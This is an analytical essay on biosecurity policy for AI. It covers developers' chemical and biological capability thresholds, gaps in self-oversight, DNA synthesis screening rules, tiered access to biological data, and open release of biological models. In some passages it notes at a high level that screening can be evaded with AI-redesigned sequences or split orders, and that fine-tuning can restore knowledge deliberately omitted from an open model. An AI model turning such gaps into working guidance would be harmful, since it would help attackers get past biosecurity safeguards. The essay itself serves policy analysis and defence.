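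Defined criteria would help with laboratory research as well. The July 2026 US policy bans funding for work whose result could seriously damage society, and reviewers could easily disagree about what that means. A RAND working paper, *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), recommends that agencies adopt an objective, transparent framework with defined criteria, which could support reviews by experts and AI systems.

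### The thresholds developers set for themselves

The leading AI companies already apply capability criteria to their own models. Anthropic has one threshold for help with making existing chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with making novel ones (CB-2). In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and in September it classified Claude Opus 5.5 the same way.

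Whether a model reaches CB-2 has become a close call. According to a copy of Anthropic's June assessment, *Claude Fable 5*, the company judged a related model, Mythos 5, to be below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Guerra told Axios in August that most of the dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed, which is consistent with Anthropic's judgment but means that some may have been.

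OpenAI's nearest equivalent to CB-1 is the "High" level for biology, which applies to a model that could meaningfully help people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since July 2025, at first as a precaution. In the earlier version of OpenAI's levels that Pannu and colleagues quote, a model could reach the next level, "Critical," by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

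These thresholds serve the goal of protection, but they don't quite match the pandemic aim. They cover chemical weapons, which can't spread from person to person. And because the thresholds concern weapons, a model that leads a well-meaning scientist into a dangerous accident might not meet them.

A developer's duty to stop can depend on what its competitors do. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* explains that under the February 2026 policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released one that was comparable or better. TuttoTech reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, reasons that if one company stops while others continue, the least careful developers may end up setting the pace.

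The argument has some force, because restraint achieves little when a good substitute is available. But two companies with equally dangerous models could use it to excuse each other indefinitely. A competitor's model is also a substitute only if the same people can get it, so a company can't justify offering its model to everyone by citing one available only to vetted customers.

### Who checks the developers

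The companies mostly check themselves. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi reads Anthropic's policy as a plan the company can change at any time. Senior executives, the board and a separate trust can veto big advances, and the company publishes an overall risk report every three to six months. The Indian Express describes outside reviewers who must be free of major conflicts of interest. But in the wording thezvi quotes, the company commits to "work towards a practice of" comprehensive public review, which is weaker than promising to have every report reviewed.

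Outsiders can also examine what a company publishes. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* looks at the public evidence behind another finding that a model had not reached CB-2, and points out that Anthropic depends on tests that take many hours of human work. The newest automated CB-2 test the reviewers knew of dated from May 2026. Slow tests are hard to repeat for every model, and reviewers can't repeat them if they see only the published results.

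A company can also fail to carry out the duty that its threshold triggers. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the filters were off in exchanges with contractors for 11 months. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its own risk report, which is to its credit, but a less candid company could have kept quiet.

Governments have some power here even without a law on biological AI. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' policy documents, notes in its entry on the system card for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that the US Federal Trade Commission has authority over what companies claim about their safety measures. The commission could pursue a company that falsely claimed a filter was running, but could do little about one that honestly described a weak threshold.

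### Different attackers, different criteria

The ten-point rule specifies whom it should stop because no duty works on everyone. This point is central to RAND's August strategy, *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (2026). Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources. A well-funded group or a state can get around such barriers, so RAND proposes deterring them by raising the costs of an attack or the odds of getting caught.

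The strategy combines nine measures. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one expands the screening of biological materials and their buyers. Two detect misuse, by monitoring the use of AI models and by sharing warning signs. The other three aim to deter attacks by providing early warning, tracing the attacker and responding rapidly to outbreaks. RAND cautions that several of the nine lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone.

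Skilled people with respectable jobs fall between the lone individual and the state. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development," according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. A scientist with a real university post would probably pass an identity check, so the better criterion for this group is whether their pattern of use calls for investigation.

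One company may see only part of that pattern. Homeland Security News Wire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarizes RAND's argument that someone who tries several models and approaches several DNA suppliers leaves signals that are each ambiguous but worrying when combined. Suppose a million innocent people use the same AI developer, DNA supplier and equipment seller, and each company flags 1 in 100 of them. Each would flag 10,000 people, but if the signals were unrelated, all three would flag only about one person in common. The actual number would be higher, because a working virologist might trigger all three, but a small team could probably still review the cases.

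Sharing the signals requires a central system, which RAND says no company, agency or country can build alone. The system would hold sensitive information about many innocent scientists, so the government would need rules on who may see that information and how long anyone may keep it.

A criterion for AI models does much less against a state, because a state can train its own model. Anthropic's highest biological threshold used to concern states. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) quotes it as covering a model that could raise a second-tier state weapons program to the level of a first-tier one. A company that found its model met this threshold could do little more than protect the model from theft and refuse to serve the government running the program.

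### Three tools under the ten-point rule

In a hypothetical example, the testing center evaluates three tools: one that predicts how proteins fold, a broad genome model that writes new DNA sequences, and a general-purpose assistant. It gives each tool to people with some laboratory training and sets them tasks involving a virus that infects only bacteria. Without any of the tools, 30 percent finish. The trials are assumed to be large enough that chance plays little part.

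| Tool | Share who finish | Does the rule apply? | Actual danger | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-folding predictor | 32 percent | No | Low | Correct |
| Broad genome model | 46 percent | Yes | Low | False alarm |
| General-purpose assistant | 37 percent | No | High when connected to other tools | Miss |

The folding predictor is the easy case. The Frontier Model Forum likewise notes that biological tools differ in risk, and focuses on those that contribute materially to design, engineering or experimental planning.

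The genome model triggers the rule because it is very good with bacterial viruses. But its developer removed the viruses of humans, animals and plants from the training data, and the model is no better with those than the free tools people already have. The stand-in task measured a real skill, but one that didn't carry over to these other viruses. If 2,000 researchers each waited three weeks for access because of this false alarm, they would lose up to 115 years of work in total, though most would find something else to do in the meantime. The center could avoid much of this loss by adding a second check, before the duty takes effect, to see whether the skill extends beyond bacterial viruses.

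The assistant has the opposite problem. It added only 7 points when the center tested it alone. Users then connected it to the folding predictor and several free design programs, which it runs for people who couldn't use them unaided. If the center had tested that combination, 51 percent would have finished.

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) separated the risks of language models from those of biological design tools. The distinction is still useful, but a criterion based on testing each kind of tool alone will miss the effects of using them together. Pannu and colleagues (2025) found that none of the small studies in the field had assessed how combining different kinds of AI tools changes the risk.

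Lowering the trigger to 5 points would have caught the assistant. But a trial would need about 1,400 people in each group, nearly four times as many as before, to detect so small a rise reliably. Testing the assistant with other tools attached would be better, although the center can't test every combination, because twenty tools can be combined in more than a million ways. It would have to start with the combinations people use and test again when those change.

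### Signs that a criterion has drifted

A criterion that starts close to its aim can drift from it without anyone intending it. The change to the CB-2 threshold shows how hard such drift can be to judge. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the threshold once concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams." Under the new wording, a model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the updated threshold among the changes to its policy, and ConductAtlas reports that the company calls the change a clarification.

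The new wording is more specific, and evaluators can probably apply it more consistently. But a model could help an expert team a great deal without replacing the world's best specialists. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as able to significantly uplift well-resourced attackers while remaining below CB-2, which sounds close to that case. Anthropic could show whether the two wordings give different results by applying both to the same model and publishing what it finds.

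Other signs are easier to spot:

- Developers' models cluster just below the threshold. If many new genome models used 9.9 × 10²² operations, companies would be designing around a limit of 10²³.
- Every new model passes the test, or none does. Either way, the test no longer helps anyone decide which models need attention.
- Scores on the test keep rising while laboratory trials show no change in what people can do, or trials show a change that the test didn't pick up.
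- Exemptions follow nationality, company size or political influence, and nobody can explain how the exempt models are safer.
- The agency reports how many forms it processed but can't name a dangerous capability that it found or ruled out.
- The review date passes, or the review considers only complaints from developers and never asks whether a harmful model got through.

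## What the choice changes for synthetic DNA, biological data and open models

Such criteria have come closest to binding law for synthetic DNA. For biological data, only competing proposals exist so far, and the US government lets AI developers decide whether to release their models. Whether officials put protection or advantage first has little effect on how a company should check DNA orders, but it matters a good deal for who may use biological data and who may download a model.

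### How DNA screening works

A supplier's software compares each ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins. A trained employee then reviews the matches, many of which indicate no danger because dangerous organisms share much of their DNA with harmless relatives. The supplier also checks that the customer exists, works where they claim to and has a plausible use for the material. A university virologist who orders part of a gene that their laboratory studies would normally receive it, but the supplier should refuse someone with no institutional affiliation who orders the same piece to a private address.

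For nearly twenty years, American suppliers screened DNA orders voluntarily or not at all. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) cites a 2006 case in which a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate checks. Suppliers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. The first government guidance, issued in 2010, was also voluntary (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*). Companies that screened therefore paid for software and reviewers, an expense competitors could avoid by not screening.

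The older screening method flags an order that closely matches a sequence on a list. An AI model can generate a protein that may do the same job as a listed one with a rather different sequence, and an order for it could pass. The 2025 study of redesigned toxins found this gap in computer tests but did not show that the new designs would be dangerous. Screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*.

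Screening by function means trying to predict what the ordered sequence would do, whatever it resembles. Mehta and Hopkins expect standards of this kind to stay useful longer than lists. They are also harder to apply, because so little functional data exists, and they may raise more false alarms. Suppose a supplier receives a million orders a year, ten of them dangerous (an invented figure, and probably far too high). If screening by resemblance flags 5,000 orders and catches six of the ten, while screening by function flags 20,000 and catches nine, the supplier has to review 15,000 more orders to stop three more dangerous ones. At half an hour each, that is 7,500 hours of work, or about four full-time reviewers. Anyone worried about a pandemic would consider that a low cost, but someone has to pay the reviewers.

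### What the American rules require

The White House replaced the 2024 framework for screening synthetic DNA just as its stricter requirements were due to take effect. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* describes the original plan. From April 2025, suppliers to federally funded researchers were to check sequences of at least 200 nucleotides, the letters of DNA, against government lists. From October 13, 2026, they were to check pieces as short as 50 nucleotides and look for sequences that contribute to disease or toxicity, even if no listed organism contains them.

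Ram (2026), writing for the legal news service Law360, described the October change as a shift from resemblance to function. Eleven days before the deadline, the government still had not issued the guidance that suppliers needed to make the change. The new policy replaced the whole framework on November 5, so the function-based stage was current for about three weeks at most.

The November policy keeps the limit of 50 nucleotides. Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen orders with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The Nuclear Threat Initiative adds that a new benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized,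 except for limited offline use.

A sequence's function may still matter under the new policy, since NIST is to maintain both a list and an algorithm for deciding which sequences are of concern. How much it matters will depend on standards that NIST has not yet written.

*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports what three American scientists told *Science* about the new US policy on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure that NIST would get the money for so much work in so little time. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought some key terms were vague, and warned that someone could split a dangerous order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that biologists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering any. She also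 worried about the benchtop DNA synthesizers already in laboratories. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back or offer trade-ins, but doesn't require it.

The biggest gap is privately funded research. By one estimate in *A risk-based framework*, about 25 percent of research on human pathogens in the United States has no federal funding. Only Congress can easily close that gap, and the main attempt is the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741), which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced on January 29, 2026. The bill would give the Secretary of Commerce a year to write rules for every company that sells synthetic DNA or synthesis machines to people in the United States.

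| | 2024 framework | Policy of November 2026 | S. 3741 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Replaced | Takes full effect in October 2027 | In committee |
| Whom it binds | Federally funded buyers | Federally funded buyers | Suppliers to the US market, and federally funded buyers |
| Shortest sequence checked | 200 nucleotides, with 50 planned for October 2026 | 50 nucleotides | For the Commerce Department to decide |
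| Check on suppliers | Mostly their own word | NIST verification and test orders | Audits and test orders at random intervals |
| Penalty | Tied to funding | Loss of funding, for up to five years | Up to $500,000 for an individual and $750,000 for a company |

The bill would also deal with part of Esvelt's worry. Suppliers would send information about suspicious orders to a shared system that protects customers' privacy, so someone could notice when orders for pieces of one dangerous sequence had gone to different companies.

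Both aims appear in the bill's text. Its first finding is that the United States "is at risk of losing its biotechnology leadership to foreign adversaries." Cotton's press release, quoted in The National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026), also promised American leadership in biosecurity. But the binding part requires suppliers to prioritize guarding against misuse of sequences that could create pathogens with pandemic potential, and it makes no check conditional on a benefit to American companies. The bill is protective if its binding duties are better evidence of its aim than its preamble.

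The goal of leadership is reflected mainly in the measures to limit the burden. Suppliers could offer faster review to universities and other institutions with a good record, and the Commerce Department would exempt products that are clearly harmless. Someone who cared only about pandemics should want both measures, since slow deliveries would also delay vaccine research. The bill's reporting duty is weaker. Each year the Secretary would have to tell Congress how many suppliers had passed verification, but not how many dangerous orders were stopped. That omission is one of the signs that a criterion is drifting from its aim.

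S. 3741 and a House bill on the same subject, H.R. 10197, were still pending in mid-November. The House bill was introduced on August 31 and then went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th) Congressional Activities*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends in January, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

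A narrower bill on technical standards for screening, H.R. 3029, has advanced further. It passed the House and reached a Senate committee on July 21. According to BillTrack50, the bill's funding for NIST is $5 million a year from 2027 to 2031. Even this modest sum could matter, because the White House made NIST's duties under the November policy subject to available funding.

### Why the aims mostly agree on DNA, and who pays

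Someone who puts protection first wants every order screened. Someone who puts national advantage first can want the same rule because a universal duty would stop careless suppliers from undercutting the American companies that already screen. Nearly all the companies that sell screening services are American, so Mehta and Hopkins think strict rules at home could create an export industry, much as strict drug regulation did for American companies that test pharmaceuticals. In the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds House Passage of Bipartisan Biosecurity and Geothermal Legislation*, committee chair Brian Babin presented H.R. 3029 as good for both security and competitiveness.

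There is little evidence for the commercial benefit. The comparison with drug testing shows that such an industry can arise, but gives little indication of how large this one would be. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that uniform standards support innovation. It draws on interviews with gene synthesis companies and with scientists who had already publicly supported legislation and so were unlikely to stress the drawbacks.

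The list of people who have asked for the rule is better evidence. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) names the signatories of a June 2026 open letter, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI. AI companies have an obvious reason to like a safeguard that puts the work on another industry. But leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed, which suggests that their companies, at least, can bear the cost.

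Smaller suppliers may find it harder to comply with a screening rule. Suppose software, verification, records and a trained reviewer cost any supplier $300,000 a year. A company with a million orders would pay 30 cents per order, and a company with 10,000 orders would pay $30. Mehta and Hopkins accept that large companies stand to gain from such a rule and could become entrenched. They want independent screening services to grow so that small suppliers can hire one. If a service charged $2 an order, the smaller company would pay $20,000 a year and could stay in business.

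The November policy also puts part of the burden on buyers. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have good reason to check purchases closely, and Esvelt expects a lot of extra work for their biosafety officers. S. 3741 would put most of the legal risk on suppliers. That seems better, since a supplier sees the sequence and has the software to check it, while a university purchasing office usually has neither.

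Without a federal law, states may act separately. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose requirements similar to those of S. 3741 within the state. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* gives California credit but warns that people could easily get around a patchwork of state rules. Suppliers would also have to follow several sets of rules, so uniform rules would again serve both safety and industry.

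### Where the aims part over foreign suppliers

Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers make 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA purchases. They think American rules could reach about half of all orders worldwide, because foreign suppliers would have to screen to sell to American buyers. They already see a similar effect in China. Although the country has no national rule on screening, two of its major suppliers, BGI and Tsingke, have joined the consortium and say they screen.

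An official who puts advantage first may prefer to shut Chinese suppliers out of the American market. That would remove the incentive Mehta and Hopkins rely on, because a supplier with no American customers to lose could stop screening. An official who puts protection first would let a Chinese company keep selling if it passed the same surprise tests as other suppliers.

Screening half of the world's synthetic DNA orders removes less than half of the risk, because an attacker will look for a supplier that doesn't screen. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Many of the others are in poorer countries, where governments often haven't considered the issue yet.

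*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out the funder Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. They include screening by more than 80 percent of suppliers, and enough secrecy that an attacker can't easily tell which suppliers might let an order through. If 80 percent of suppliers screened and nine in ten of those recognized a dangerous order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would fail 72 percent of the time, but one who knew which suppliers to choose might not fail at all. The November policy conflicts somewhat with the secrecy target, because funded researchers must be able to find out which suppliers have a certificate. A law that covered every supplier would reduce the problem.

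Other governments are making slow progress on screening. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would make it mandatory, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the act to be adopted in 2027. Britain has had voluntary guidance since October 2024. A New Zealand bill that would mandate screening has stalled over its provisions on genetically modified organisms.

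Someone who puts protection first would give screening software to poorer countries for free, since an unscreened order anywhere can start an outbreak that reaches everyone, while someone hoping for an export industry would rather sell it. The Hindustan Times article proposes that India offer affordable upkeep of screening to laboratories at home and across the Global South, so American companies may face competition in that market. That competition would reduce the American lead but also help protect Americans.

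### Which biological data to restrict

Screening catches a dangerous design when someone tries to turn it into a molecule. Controls on data would act earlier, by making it harder to train a model that could produce the design.

The main proposal for such controls, *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, appeared in *Science* in February 2026. It would restrict a narrow band of new pathogen data and leave everything else open. Pannu had put the same idea to Congress two months earlier. The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, numbered 0 to 4 and modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. The great majority of biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Higher levels are for data from which a model could learn what makes a virus dangerous, and access conditions get stricter at each level.

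A simplified version with invented entries shows how such tiers work.

| Concern | Example | Who could use the data |
|---|---|---|
| None | Genomes of crops and soil bacteria | Anyone |
| Low | New genomes of viruses that infect farm animals | Anyone who registers |
| Medium | New measurements of how antibodies bind to a human virus | Researchers with a confirmed identity and institution |
| High | New measurements of what makes a human virus spread more easily | Vetted researchers, inside a secure computing environment |

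The limit to new data is sensible because thousands of people already have copies of published virus genomes, and a government can't recall those copies. But many of the measurements of function that a future model would need don't exist yet, so a laboratory can assign a level to them before anyone publishes them.

The benefit of the restriction depends on how much such measurements improve a model, which researchers could test safely with viruses that infect only bacteria. They would train two copies of a model, one with extra functional data, and compare how well each predicts the effects of changes that neither has seen. If the extra data raised accuracy from 60 to 90 percent, that would be a strong reason to restrict the equivalent data on human viruses, while a rise from 60 to 62 percent would hardly justify the effort.

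Plans driven by strategic competition address the opposite worry, that American researchers have too little usable data. Members of Congress introduced bills in March 2026 for large biological datasets ready for AI training, and the Web of Biological Data Act followed in both chambers on June 11. It would create the single point of entry that NSCEB recommended in 2025, especially for data that the federal government manages or funds. The commission says this could let researchers spend less time preparing data and more time training models and designing new biological functions, with the ultimate purpose of ensuring that America outcompetes China and other competitors. The administration's Genesis Mission, which Nextgov describes as an effort since November 2025 to use AI to drive American innovation, has a similar aim.

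The tiers and the single entrance can easily coexist. If the new system linked 10,000 datasets and the tiers restricted 50 of them, researchers could still use 99.5 percent without a check. The entrance would also be a convenient place to run the checks on the other 50. Congress would need to require that every dataset get a level before it is added, since restricting a sensitive dataset does little after a year of downloads. Congress should also avoid judging the system's managers by the number of datasets they open, because that would tempt them to assign low levels.

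The tiers conflict with a policy of advantage because they restrict access according to how dangerous the data is, while the policy restricts it largely according to where the user comes from.

| | Crop genomes | Sensitive new data on a human virus |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher at an American university | Both aims favor open access | Protection calls for a check, advantage for quick access |
| Researcher at a Chinese university | Protection favors open access, advantage a restriction | Both favor a restriction, though protection could allow a vetted vaccine team |

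A single system could apply both tests, but it should record which one led to a refusal. Otherwise nobody could tell whether the restrictions were preventing outbreaks or only keeping useful crop data from a rival.

The aims also align on protecting data from theft. The National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure* describes a September 2026 bill, H.R. 10568, under which the federal cybersecurity agency would help protect systems that hold genomic sequences and "other sensitive biometric data." That wording suggests a concern with data about people. The bill would also help protect pathogen data if the agency read it broadly enough, but better security does not prevent misuse by authorized users.

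### The objection from poorer countries

Scientists in poorer countries have reason to object to the tiers. Many new pathogens turn up where they work, and they often collect the samples. If the measurements made from those samples go into a secure system run from Washington or London, the scientists who supplied the samples may need foreign permission to use the measurements. A small institute may have no compliance office to vouch for its staff, and its connection to the system may be slow or expensive.

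A tier system could lead countries to stop sharing samples, which would leave everyone less safe even if no dangerous data leaked. Indonesia withheld samples of H5N1 bird flu from the World Health Organization in 2007 because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

GISAID, a database that grew out of disputes over bird flu data, offers a partial answer. Users must identify themselves and agree to credit the laboratories that supplied the sequences. Under those terms, scientists in many countries shared genomes of the COVID-19 virus within days. But some scientists have complained of losing access without a clear explanation. A new system would therefore need to publish its reasons for refusals, set a deadline for decisions and let applicants appeal to someone other than the person who refused them. Regional bodies in Africa, Asia and Latin America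 could do the vetting for their own scientists.

An official who puts protection first has to take this objection seriously, because a laboratory near the start of an outbreak may be the first that can recognize it. That official would meet the objection by paying for the computing and the connection. The objection is more fundamental for an official who wants data mainly as a national asset, who has no particular reason to give foreign scientists access except in exchange for their samples.

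### Whether to release biological models openly

An open-weight model carries much of what it learned from its data, so a government that restricts a dataset also has to consider models trained on it.

The case for releasing a model openly starts with the benefits to ordinary science. Other researchers can check an open model's results, adapt it to an organism its developer never considered, and run it on confidential data without sending that data to a company. A laboratory with little money can use it for years. Nobody can withdraw it during an outbreak or block a legitimate use by mistake, as happened to the mpox researchers who relied on AlphaFold 3's online service. These advantages may lead to countermeasures sooner.

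Releasing models openly also brings national influence. Students and companies around the world that build on American models will tend to adopt American tools and standards too, which is presumably part of what the White House means by the geostrategic value of open models. But Chinese laboratories can also download an open model, and officials who want to keep American biological data from China have reason to worry about a model trained on it. An official seeking national advantage could therefore favor either release to gain users or secrecy to keep a lead.

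The main argument against releasing a model openly is that it can lead to mistakes nobody can correct. When researchers found the gap in DNA screening software in 2025, companies could send out a fix. The developer of an open model can also publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it. Users can also remove safeguards, and the developer has no record of who is using the model or for what.

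Some developers try to avoid the problem by leaving certain data out of training. The openly released Evo models, for example, were trained without data on human and animal viruses. This is better than filtering a model's answers, because the model has learned less that a user could unlock. It also takes away little of the model's usefulness, since the Evo models could still design working bacteriophages.

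However, someone with suitable data can restore an open model's missing knowledge of viruses through further training, which takes far less computing power than training a model from scratch, and many virus genomes are public. An evaluator should therefore test the model both as published and after an attempt to restore that knowledge. The omission also makes the model less useful to people designing vaccines against those viruses.

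The data tiers would help most here. If a developer leaves data out of a model's training, a determined user can add it back after some delay when anyone can download it. This is much harder when the data stays in a secure environment. A developer could publish a model trained on open data and offer a version trained on restricted data only to people with permission to see it.

Such an arrangement is a form of managed access, which falls between publishing a model and keeping it secret. Usually the model stays on the developer's computers and approved users send it requests, so the developer can log use, investigate anything suspicious and withdraw access. A looser form gives approved researchers their own copy, as Google DeepMind does with AlphaFold 3 for academics who apply. That keeps more of the scientific benefit, but if a copy leaks, the developer is in the same position as after an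 open release.

Managed access would be less of a nuisance if scientists had to prove who they are only once. A university that has passed the customer check for synthetic DNA could use the same credential to access models and restricted data. Each of the three systems would still need monitoring for unusual use, because a skilled insider who passed the check could access them all.

An invented example shows when it is worth delaying publication of a model's parameters. A developer already offers a model through managed access. Publishing the parameters would speed up work on medicines and save 60 more lives a year for five years, or 300 in all. If the model is dangerous, publication would also cause 2,000 deaths. A six-month test could reliably show whether it is dangerous.

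With a 5 percent chance of danger, publishing at once saves 200 lives on average, which is 300 minus 5 percent of 2,000. Testing first, and publishing only if the model passes, saves about 257, which is 95 percent of the 270 lives still to be saved after six months. Testing saves more lives on average whenever the chance of danger is above about 1.7 percent. A less reliable test would save fewer, because some dangerous models would pass it.

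The result changes if a good substitute already exists. If 90 percent of the people who would misuse the model could use another one instead, publishing a dangerous model would add 200 deaths rather than 2,000. Publishing would then save more lives than it took even if the model was dangerous, so there would be no reason to wait for the test. The exception is when medical researchers could also switch to the substitute, because publication would then save fewer than 300 lives. An official who also counts national influence, and believes the claims about it, will be more willing to publish without a test.

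American rules leave all of this to the developer. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* confirms that the July 2026 research policy does not restrict most work on such models, so a university laboratory could publish a capable one without asking anyone. But if the laboratory used federal money to order DNA that the model had designed, it would have to buy from a certified supplier once the November policy is in full force. Screening DNA orders is a much stronger safeguard than the earlier ones, which is a good reason to finish the work on it first. It is not enough on its own, though, because many suppliers abroad may not screen at all.

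### The three decisions compared

| Decision | Where the aims agree | Where they conflict | Fact that would settle the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic DNA | Every supplier to the American market should check orders and customers | Whether to keep buying from Chinese suppliers that screen, and whether to give screening tools away abroad | Whether suppliers shut out of the American market stop screening |
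| Biological data | Most data should be easy to use, and sensitive data needs protection from theft | Whether to restrict access by the danger of the data or the nationality of the user | How much the restricted data improves a model's ability with dangerous viruses |
| Open biological models | Developers can publish models that add no dangerous ability | Whether to publish a capable model early for the sake of influence, before anyone knows how dangerous it is | What the model adds beyond existing substitutes once users have removed its safeguards and retrained it |
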